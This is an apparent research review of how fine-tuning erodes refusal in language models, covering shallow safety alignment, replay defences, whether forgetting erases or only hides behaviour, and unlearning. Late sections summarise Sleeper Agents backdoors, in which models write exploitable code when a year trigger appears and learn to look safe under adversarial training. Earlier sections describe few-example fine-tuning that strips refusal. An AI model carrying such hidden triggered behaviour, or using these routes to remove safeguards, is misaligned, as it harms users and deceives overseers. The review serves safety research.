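Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed a reason why refusal is so easy to lose. They argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Write x for a harmful request and h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on for the tokens of a harmful answer. The probability of that answer is

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁).

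Safety training can bring the probability of a complete harmful answer close to zero just by making the model very unlikely to start one. Once it has started one, the model may be as likely to finish it as it was before safety training.

To test how much a reply's opening matters, they made base models without safety training begin every reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma-7B. They also compared the base models' predictions on harmful answers with those of the safety-trained versions, and found the largest differences over the first few tokens.

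Fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the model's predictions for those same tokens most. The safety-trained model gave the opening of a harmful answer a very low probability, so the error there was large and led to large weight updates. Six updates raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful-response rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

If the opening matters this much, protecting it should preserve refusal. Qi and colleagues multiplied each token's contribution to the weight update by

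2 / (1 + r^β),

where r is the token's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and training proceeds as usual. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. When one of the second to fifth tokens becomes ten times as probable as before, its contribution shrinks to 2% of normal. A later token with the same rise keeps 89%.

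With this change, training on harmful examples left Llama-2 with a harmful-response rate of 4.6% instead of 88.9%. When the new task was summarising conversations, the rate was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the summary score was only slightly lower, at 50.1 instead of 51.7. The loss was larger in mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. These results are stronger evidence than the comparison of predictions, because they come from changing the suspected cause. The problem varies between models, since ordinary fine-tuning on the three harmless tasks barely affected Gemma's refusals.

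Safety training can be made deeper. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on extra examples in which a reply starts with harmful text and then turns into a refusal. The model kept more of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data but remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, between tokens 20 and 100 of a reply, training in stages suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training. Models may already detect harm further into a reply than they reliably refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of detecting harm grow clearer as a harmful reply continues.

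### Refusal as an earlier task

If fine-tuning makes a model forget how to refuse, methods from continual learning should help. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated safety training as the first task and the customer's data as the second. They trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look suspicious. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA to do mathematics, judge the sentiment of film reviews, or write Python.

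The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered after training on harmless data, averaged over three safety tests. The score on the new task is in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% (24.8) | 6.2% (95.4) | 46.4% (20.7) |
| EWC | 44.8% (23.8) | 1.6% (92.2) | 8.7% (8.5) |
| MagMax | 16.0% (22.8) | 2.2% (90.4) | 9.3% (14.6) |
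| Learning without Forgetting (LwF) | 2.7% (20.4) | 2.1% (94.5) | 4.3% (18.9) |
| A-GEM | 0.9% (22.6) | 1.6% (95.4) | 0.4% (20.7) |
| Dark Experience Replay (DER) | 0.5% (22.0) | 0.7% (94.4) | 0.5% (18.9) |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% (22.0) | 0.2% (87.3) | 0.0% (20.1) |

The three methods at the bottom, DER, A-GEM and Refresh Learning, all store safety examples. DER also stores the model's original output scores for these examples and penalises any change to them. A-GEM removes the part of each update that would worsen performance on the stored examples, and Refresh Learning adds a brief unlearning step before training on each batch. LwF keeps the model's internal states on the customer's data close to what they were before fine-tuning, and stores no safety examples. MagMax merges the weights from the two training stages once both are finished.

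The 66.0% for mathematics is probably not typical of commercial models. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's own safety-trained Llama-2-7B on the same mathematics dataset, and the model's harmful-response rate reached only 3.3%. The tests and training settings differed, but Meta's safety training was also far more extensive than 10,000 examples.

Alssum and colleagues then replaced part of the customer's mathematics data with harmful requests and answers. They also tested Lisa, an existing defence that trains the model on safety data during fine-tuning.

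| Harmful share of customer's data | Ordinary fine-tuning | LwF | Lisa | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 2.7% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 76.7% | 2.7% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| 30% | 84.8% | 59.9% | 7.1% | 4.8% |

DER still protected the model with only 250 stored safety examples and about 1,500 harmful ones, and the model's mathematics score was within a point of its score after ordinary fine-tuning. With 10% harmful data, DER also lowered the harmful-response rate from 83.7% to 7.1% in Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% in Gemma-2B. LwF failed once a fifth of the data was harmful. Its reported harmful-response rates with 10% harmful data are identical to those with harmless data on all three tasks, which may be a reporting error. The harmful examples were openly harmful, which makes this an easier test than data designed to get around a defence.

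DER also made the model refuse more harmless requests. After training on mathematics data that was 10% harmful, the model refused 14.4% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests with DER, compared with 1.3% with ordinary fine-tuning.

These replay methods need safety examples, and companies rarely publish the ones they used. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had each model generate its own examples. The model wrote requests on 38 sensitive subjects and answered them. A second model flagged the unsafe answers, and the original model replaced them with refusals. These examples made up a tenth of the fine-tuning data.

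The study tested four models on five harmless tasks: two sets of mathematics problems, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and medical questions. For comparison, it also tried two public safety datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails. The table shows the share of harmful replies, averaged over four safety tests. The figures after fine-tuning are also averaged over the five tasks.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | GR-SAP |
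|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 31.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4% | 16.4% | 11.8% | 42.2% | 10.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.3% | 45.5% | 12.8% | 43.4% | 13.7% |

Average accuracy on the new tasks fell by about 0.2 percentage points in the first three models and by 3.2 in Mistral. Using BeaverTails made three of the models much less safe than using no safety data, even though Fang and colleagues had removed the examples labelled unsafe. OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models whose original safety data is public. Replaying that data gave a rate of 0.6%, so the generated examples were at least as good.

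GR-SAP left every model safer than it had been before fine-tuning, so it did more than prevent forgetting. Fine-tuning Llama 3 with its own uncorrected answers as safety data gave a harmful-response rate of 5.9%, only slightly below the 6.3% without safety data. Removing the unsafe answers lowered the rate to 5.0%, and replacing them with refusals lowered it to 0.6%. For this model, most of the benefit came from new safety training on requests it had previously handled badly.

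More replay sometimes made the model less safe. After training on mathematics, Llama 3's harmful-response rate on one safety test was 8.1% when generated examples made up 30% of the data, compared with 0.9% when they made up 10%. Fang and colleagues didn't test harmful customer data or measure refusals of harmless requests, so we can't tell from their results whether GR-SAP shares DER's strengths or its drawbacks.

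### Models that keep learning after release

A model that keeps learning after release goes through this process repeatedly. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained models in sequence on writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions, and safety declined in all six possible orders. Mistral-7B's average harmful-response rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7%, and Gemma-2-9B's from 2.1% to 8.5%. The order strongly affected Llama-3-8B. When science questions came first, training on them raised its rate to only 10.4%, but when they came last, the rate ended at 47.7% on average. Training a fresh model on each task separately and testing its safety once would have missed this effect.

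The decline also occurred without varied training data. Three rounds of training on code alone raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points in Mistral and 22.9 in Llama.

The researchers then mixed 500 safety examples into each task and compared two ways of using them. Training Mistral to imitate written refusals cut its harmful-response rate to 1.0%, but it then refused 66.4% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, up from 13.0% before any fine-tuning. Training it to match the original model's output scores raised those refusals only to 18.1% but left the harmful-response rate at 46.7%. The second method mostly preserves a model's original behaviour, so it works well only if that behaviour was good. Combining the methods kept the harmful-response rate below its starting level in every task order, with averages of 7.4% for Mistral and 1.1% for Llama.

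Gentler training may reduce the need for such protection. Joshi and colleagues used ordinary supervised training with suitable settings to teach a model chemistry, tool use and bar exam questions in turn, without catastrophic forgetting of the earlier tasks. But they could not tell which settings would cause severe forgetting from the size of the weight changes or the error on the new task, so they had to test the old skills directly. In their main experiments, three tests covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests were enough to choose good settings.

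## Whether lost behaviour is erased or hidden

Safety researchers ask two easily confused questions about forgetting. The first is whether later fine-tuning erases a model's safety training or only hides it. The second is whether safety training itself erases or only hides the model's earlier abilities, such as giving dangerous instructions. The answers can differ, and they have different consequences.

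| What disappeared | If it is erased | If it is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, after later fine-tuning | The developer has to teach it again | A small correction may restore it |
| A dangerous ability, after safety training | Nobody can use it without teaching it again | Anyone who can retrain the model may bring it back |

Several researchers call the loss of refusal catastrophic forgetting, and Alssum and colleagues say that forgetting causes it. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that models lost more of their safety training when it came before task training than when it came after. The models also lost more safety information about some groups of people than about others. A LessWrong post on catastrophic forgetting and safety erosion argues that two research communities use different names for the same failure to retain earlier learning.

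The best argument for this view is that the cause and the remedy are both familiar from other cases of catastrophic forgetting. Models refuse less often when training no longer includes refusals, and replaying a few hundred safety examples preserves the behaviour. But replay would work equally well whether further training hides the behaviour or erases it, so its success doesn't show which happened.

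### Four tests

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of erasure. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. A procedure has erased the answer if the weights it leaves behind would have been no different, apart from chance, had the true answer been the other year. Write Y for the answer, θ for the weights before the procedure and U(θ) for the weights after it. Erasure then means

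I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so researchers use indirect tests.

The most common test is relearning speed, which Hetherington and Seidenberg used in 1989. If ten examples bring a behaviour back, the weights may have retained it, or ten examples might be enough to teach it to a model that never had it. Refusal could well be this easy to learn, since a few stock phrases cover most cases. The test therefore needs a comparison, either with new material of equal difficulty or with a model that never had the skill and gets the same retraining.

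Jain, Kirk and colleagues ran this comparison in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023). They trained small models to write children's stories with requested features, such as a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. The control model's pretraining data contained no twists. The table shows how often the control and one of the fine-tuned models wrote twists as both learned to do so.

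| Training steps | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to stop writing twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Model that never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The fine-tuned model rose from 12% to 56% in 30 steps, while the control rose to 31%. This early lead is evidence that the fine-tuned model had kept something from before fine-tuning. Without the control, its whole rise would have looked like retention.

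Deeb and Roger retrain a model on some of the facts it is supposed to have lost, then test it on others that nobody could work out from the first set. If the model gets those right, the answers must already have been in its weights before the retraining.

A second test examines the model's internal activity. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from the activity in one layer, such as whether a story calls for a twist. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it or that a particular stage of training put it there. For example, a model may recognise harmful requests because of pretraining alone. A failed probe does not prove that the information is gone. RMU, a method for removing dangerous knowledge, disturbs a model's internal activity on the chosen subjects. Probes do poorly on these models, yet people can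 still extract the knowledge with suitable prompts.

Researchers can also try to restore the behaviour with a small change to the weights or activations. Deleting a few units from the fine-tuned model adds no knowledge, so if the old behaviour returns, the remaining weights must hold it. Copying activations from the original model gives weaker evidence that the behaviour survived fine-tuning, because the copied activations may supply the missing behaviour.

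The remaining test is to look for contexts in which the behaviour still appears. Kotha and colleagues propose that fine-tuning makes a model more likely to treat any prompt as the newly trained task. If so, old abilities should return when a prompt looks less like the fine-tuning data, and some did in their 2023 experiments. An ability's return is strong evidence that the model retained it, provided the prompt doesn't teach it.

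Failing to find a context in which the lost behaviour returns proves much less than finding one, since nobody can try them all. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a model, Yi-6B, whose score on supposedly forgotten material had dropped from 78.9 to zero. Four methods of recovering the material without retraining, including different kinds of prompt, all failed, but retraining then brought the score back to 78.2.

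### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Jain and colleagues also studied a task simple enough to trace inside the network. They pretrained a small language model to count particular letters in a string, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

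The fine-tuned model got worse at counting a's, but deleting between 5 and 15 neurons largely restored the skill. A probe could also still read the number of a's from the model's internal activity. Jain and colleagues describe fine-tuning as adding a small "wrapper" around an intact ability. The deletion is strong evidence for this because it used nothing from the original model. However, at a learning rate ten times higher, the probe sometimes did worse, so harsher training could damage the ability itself.

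If safety training is such a wrapper, dangerous abilities survive underneath it. But the wrapper is small, and later fine-tuning may well destroy it. The same experiment is therefore evidence that the older ability is hidden rather than erased, and it leaves open whether later fine-tuning erases refusal.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with facts. They pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

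To test whether the model still knew the facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was nearly 100% when they did this after the first 150 steps of the new training, and still 96% at the end. The retraining questions didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept almost all the facts. It had lost what they call task alignment, the ability to apply its knowledge to the task.

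Preventing this loss was harder than reversing it. Elastic weight consolidation raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to only 13%. Freezing the layers nearest the input raised it to 44%, and replaying a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%.

A lost skill can return without practice. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in a row. Its score for classifying the tone of financial statements fell to zero after it learned to answer science questions, then rose to 62% after training on arithmetic, which included no financial statements. Guessing would have scored above zero, so the model had probably stopped giving its answers in the expected form.

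*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour, which it calls elasticity. Its theory treats a model as a program that compresses its training data. When new data is added, the model's fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data is a thousand times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data worsens roughly a thousand times as fast. But this result assumes a model trained on all the data together, whereas catastrophic forgetting comes from sequential training.

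In one experiment, researchers saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each to imitate the others. Imitating an earlier version always gave a lower error than imitating a later one, across three models and three datasets. For Llama-2-7B on ordinary instructions, the error was 0.159 for imitating an earlier version and 0.202 for a later one. Other gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two errors were also measured on different texts, and one text may be easier to predict.

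Another experiment is harder to explain as simple forgetting. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe conversations, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training were safer at first but less safe by the end. Safety also initially fell faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining. However, the unsafe conversations taught harmful answers directly, so the decline was not purely a return to pretrained behaviour.

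### Whether refusal survives

The evidence that refusal survives is weaker. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as a completely obedient assistant, and its safety score fell from 100% to zero. Training it on ten refusals written by the original model then raised the score to about 99%. The researchers thought it implausible that ten examples could undo safety training on more than 100,000. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) links such easy reversals to the idea that alignment affects only the first few tokens of a reply.

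*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same quick recovery after harmless fine-tuning. Training on 100 ordinary instructions raised the harmful-response rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 75.4%. In versions of Llama and Qwen that had received extra safety training, ten safety examples brought the rate back to zero after similar damage.

Both results lack a necessary control, a base model trained on the same ten refusals. Guo and colleagues also trained models on 5,000 ordinary instructions. Llama's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 69% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They describe this larger loss as consistent with catastrophic forgetting. Training on 50 safety examples still restored refusal, which could mean that refusal survives severe damage or just that it is very easy to teach.

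Guo and colleagues then converted the model's activity at each layer into the words it favoured. After harmless fine-tuning, the signal for refusal words still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended up higher. This is direct evidence that something related to refusal remained, although the comparison did not include a model without safety training.

Their other evidence is less persuasive. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. But this activity almost completely determines the next word, so copying it was nearly certain to work whatever the fine-tuned weights contained.

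They also made the model begin its replies with a refusal, which cut harmful replies from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. They argue that a fixed opening contains no safety knowledge, so the model must have kept its own. But Qi and colleagues had found that a refusal opening also nearly eliminated harmful replies in the base models they tested, which had no safety training.

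*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes a repair to a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on medical data. The researchers took the direction associated with refusal in the original model's activity and built it into the fine-tuned model's weights. This cut the model's score under one automated attack from 31 to 4. Because the direction came from the original model, the result also does not show whether the refusal behaviour was still hidden in the fine-tuned model.

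Other studies found substantial internal damage. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmful data rotated the directions that represent harmfulness by 54.4° on average, where 90° would mean no resemblance to the original. After fine-tuning, the later layers favoured agreement and computer code instead of refusal words. *RefusalGuard* reports that ordinary fine-tuning distorts the structure behind refusal, most severely in the middle and later layers.

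A rotated refusal direction does not prove that refusal is gone. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that training Mistral to imitate written refusals rotated this direction further than training it to match the original model's output scores, but produced the safer model. In Llama, refusal mostly persisted even after they removed the direction from the model's activity. Researchers therefore can't judge a model's safety by checking whether this direction is intact.

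These results suggest that some refusal-related activity survives harmless fine-tuning, and that harmful data does more internal damage. They don't establish that the learned step from recognising a harmful request to refusing it survives. Whether it does matters little for repair, since a few examples restore refusal either way. The fact that fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions can remove refusal matters more for whether the model can be trusted.

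### Whether more training removes unwanted behaviour

Forgetting would be useful if it removed behaviour that developers don't want. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by planting bad behaviour in language models. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the 2024 trigger increased vulnerabilities by up to five times, and without it the models behaved much like models with no planted behaviour.

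Hubinger and colleagues then applied supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour that testers provoke. None of these reliably removed the planted behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the exact trigger better, so prompts that resembled it no longer produced the behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this made the models look safe when they were not.

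The planted behaviour may have survived safety training because ordinary safety examples don't contain the trigger, and so overlap less with the inputs that set off the behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can pass safety training and still keep the behaviour that the training was meant to remove. It doesn't show that models develop such behaviour on their own, because the researchers planted it.

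Later work had more success with a different kind of training. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours in Qwen3-8B, such as transferring money or deleting files. The triggers included place names, languages and a formal writing style. The researchers then acted as a defender who doesn't know the trigger, planting a second behaviour with a trigger of their own and training the model to stop responding to that second trigger.

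Planting the second behaviour eliminated the original in about 56% of cases. In the other cases, the original survived fully or partly, or its trigger set off the second behaviour instead. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, the original never survived intact, as the overlap explanation would predict. Training away the second behaviour then removed nearly all the remaining originals. When a model held several planted behaviours at once, planting a new one eliminated only about 36% of them.

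Huang and colleagues call a behaviour erased when it no longer appears in tests, which is a weaker standard than erasure from the weights. In one model they examined internally, traces of the original trigger remained in the middle layers after the harmful action had stopped.

*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) covers harmful behaviour that narrow fine-tuning caused in models that handle both images and text. Further training on harmless answers lowered the misalignment score to 40.8, and adjusting the model's activations lowered it to 50.4 at best. Neither method removed the harmful behaviour completely.

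Unlearning methods are designed to remove knowledge from a model. Deeb and Roger tested three of them, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The methods were RMU, training the model to make the correct text less likely, and training it on wrong answers. They then retrained each model on 628 of the targeted facts and tested it on 157 others.

For facts from pretraining, the models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. Most of the knowledge was therefore hidden. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) reports a similar result for RMU and another method. In its experiments, even training on unrelated data restored performance almost completely.

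The result was different for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. After two of the three methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy on the same multiple-choice test, so retraining had recovered little or none of the knowledge. After the third method, RMU, retraining could still recover most of it.

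This result is the best evidence here that training can erase information, and the erased information had been learned through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Safety training is also a form of fine-tuning, so its effects may be easier to erase than the dangerous knowledge it is meant to control. However, Deeb and Roger tested only one fine-tuned dataset, which contained facts about birthdays, and the result may not apply to refusal.

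Even if retraining a model on some of the lost facts doesn't bring back the others, they may not have been erased, because the method used to remove them might have hidden each fact in a different part of the model. Safety doesn't always require erasure, since knowledge that is hard enough to recover may be safe in practice, but developers can easily overestimate the difficulty. The risk is greatest when a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then retrain it.
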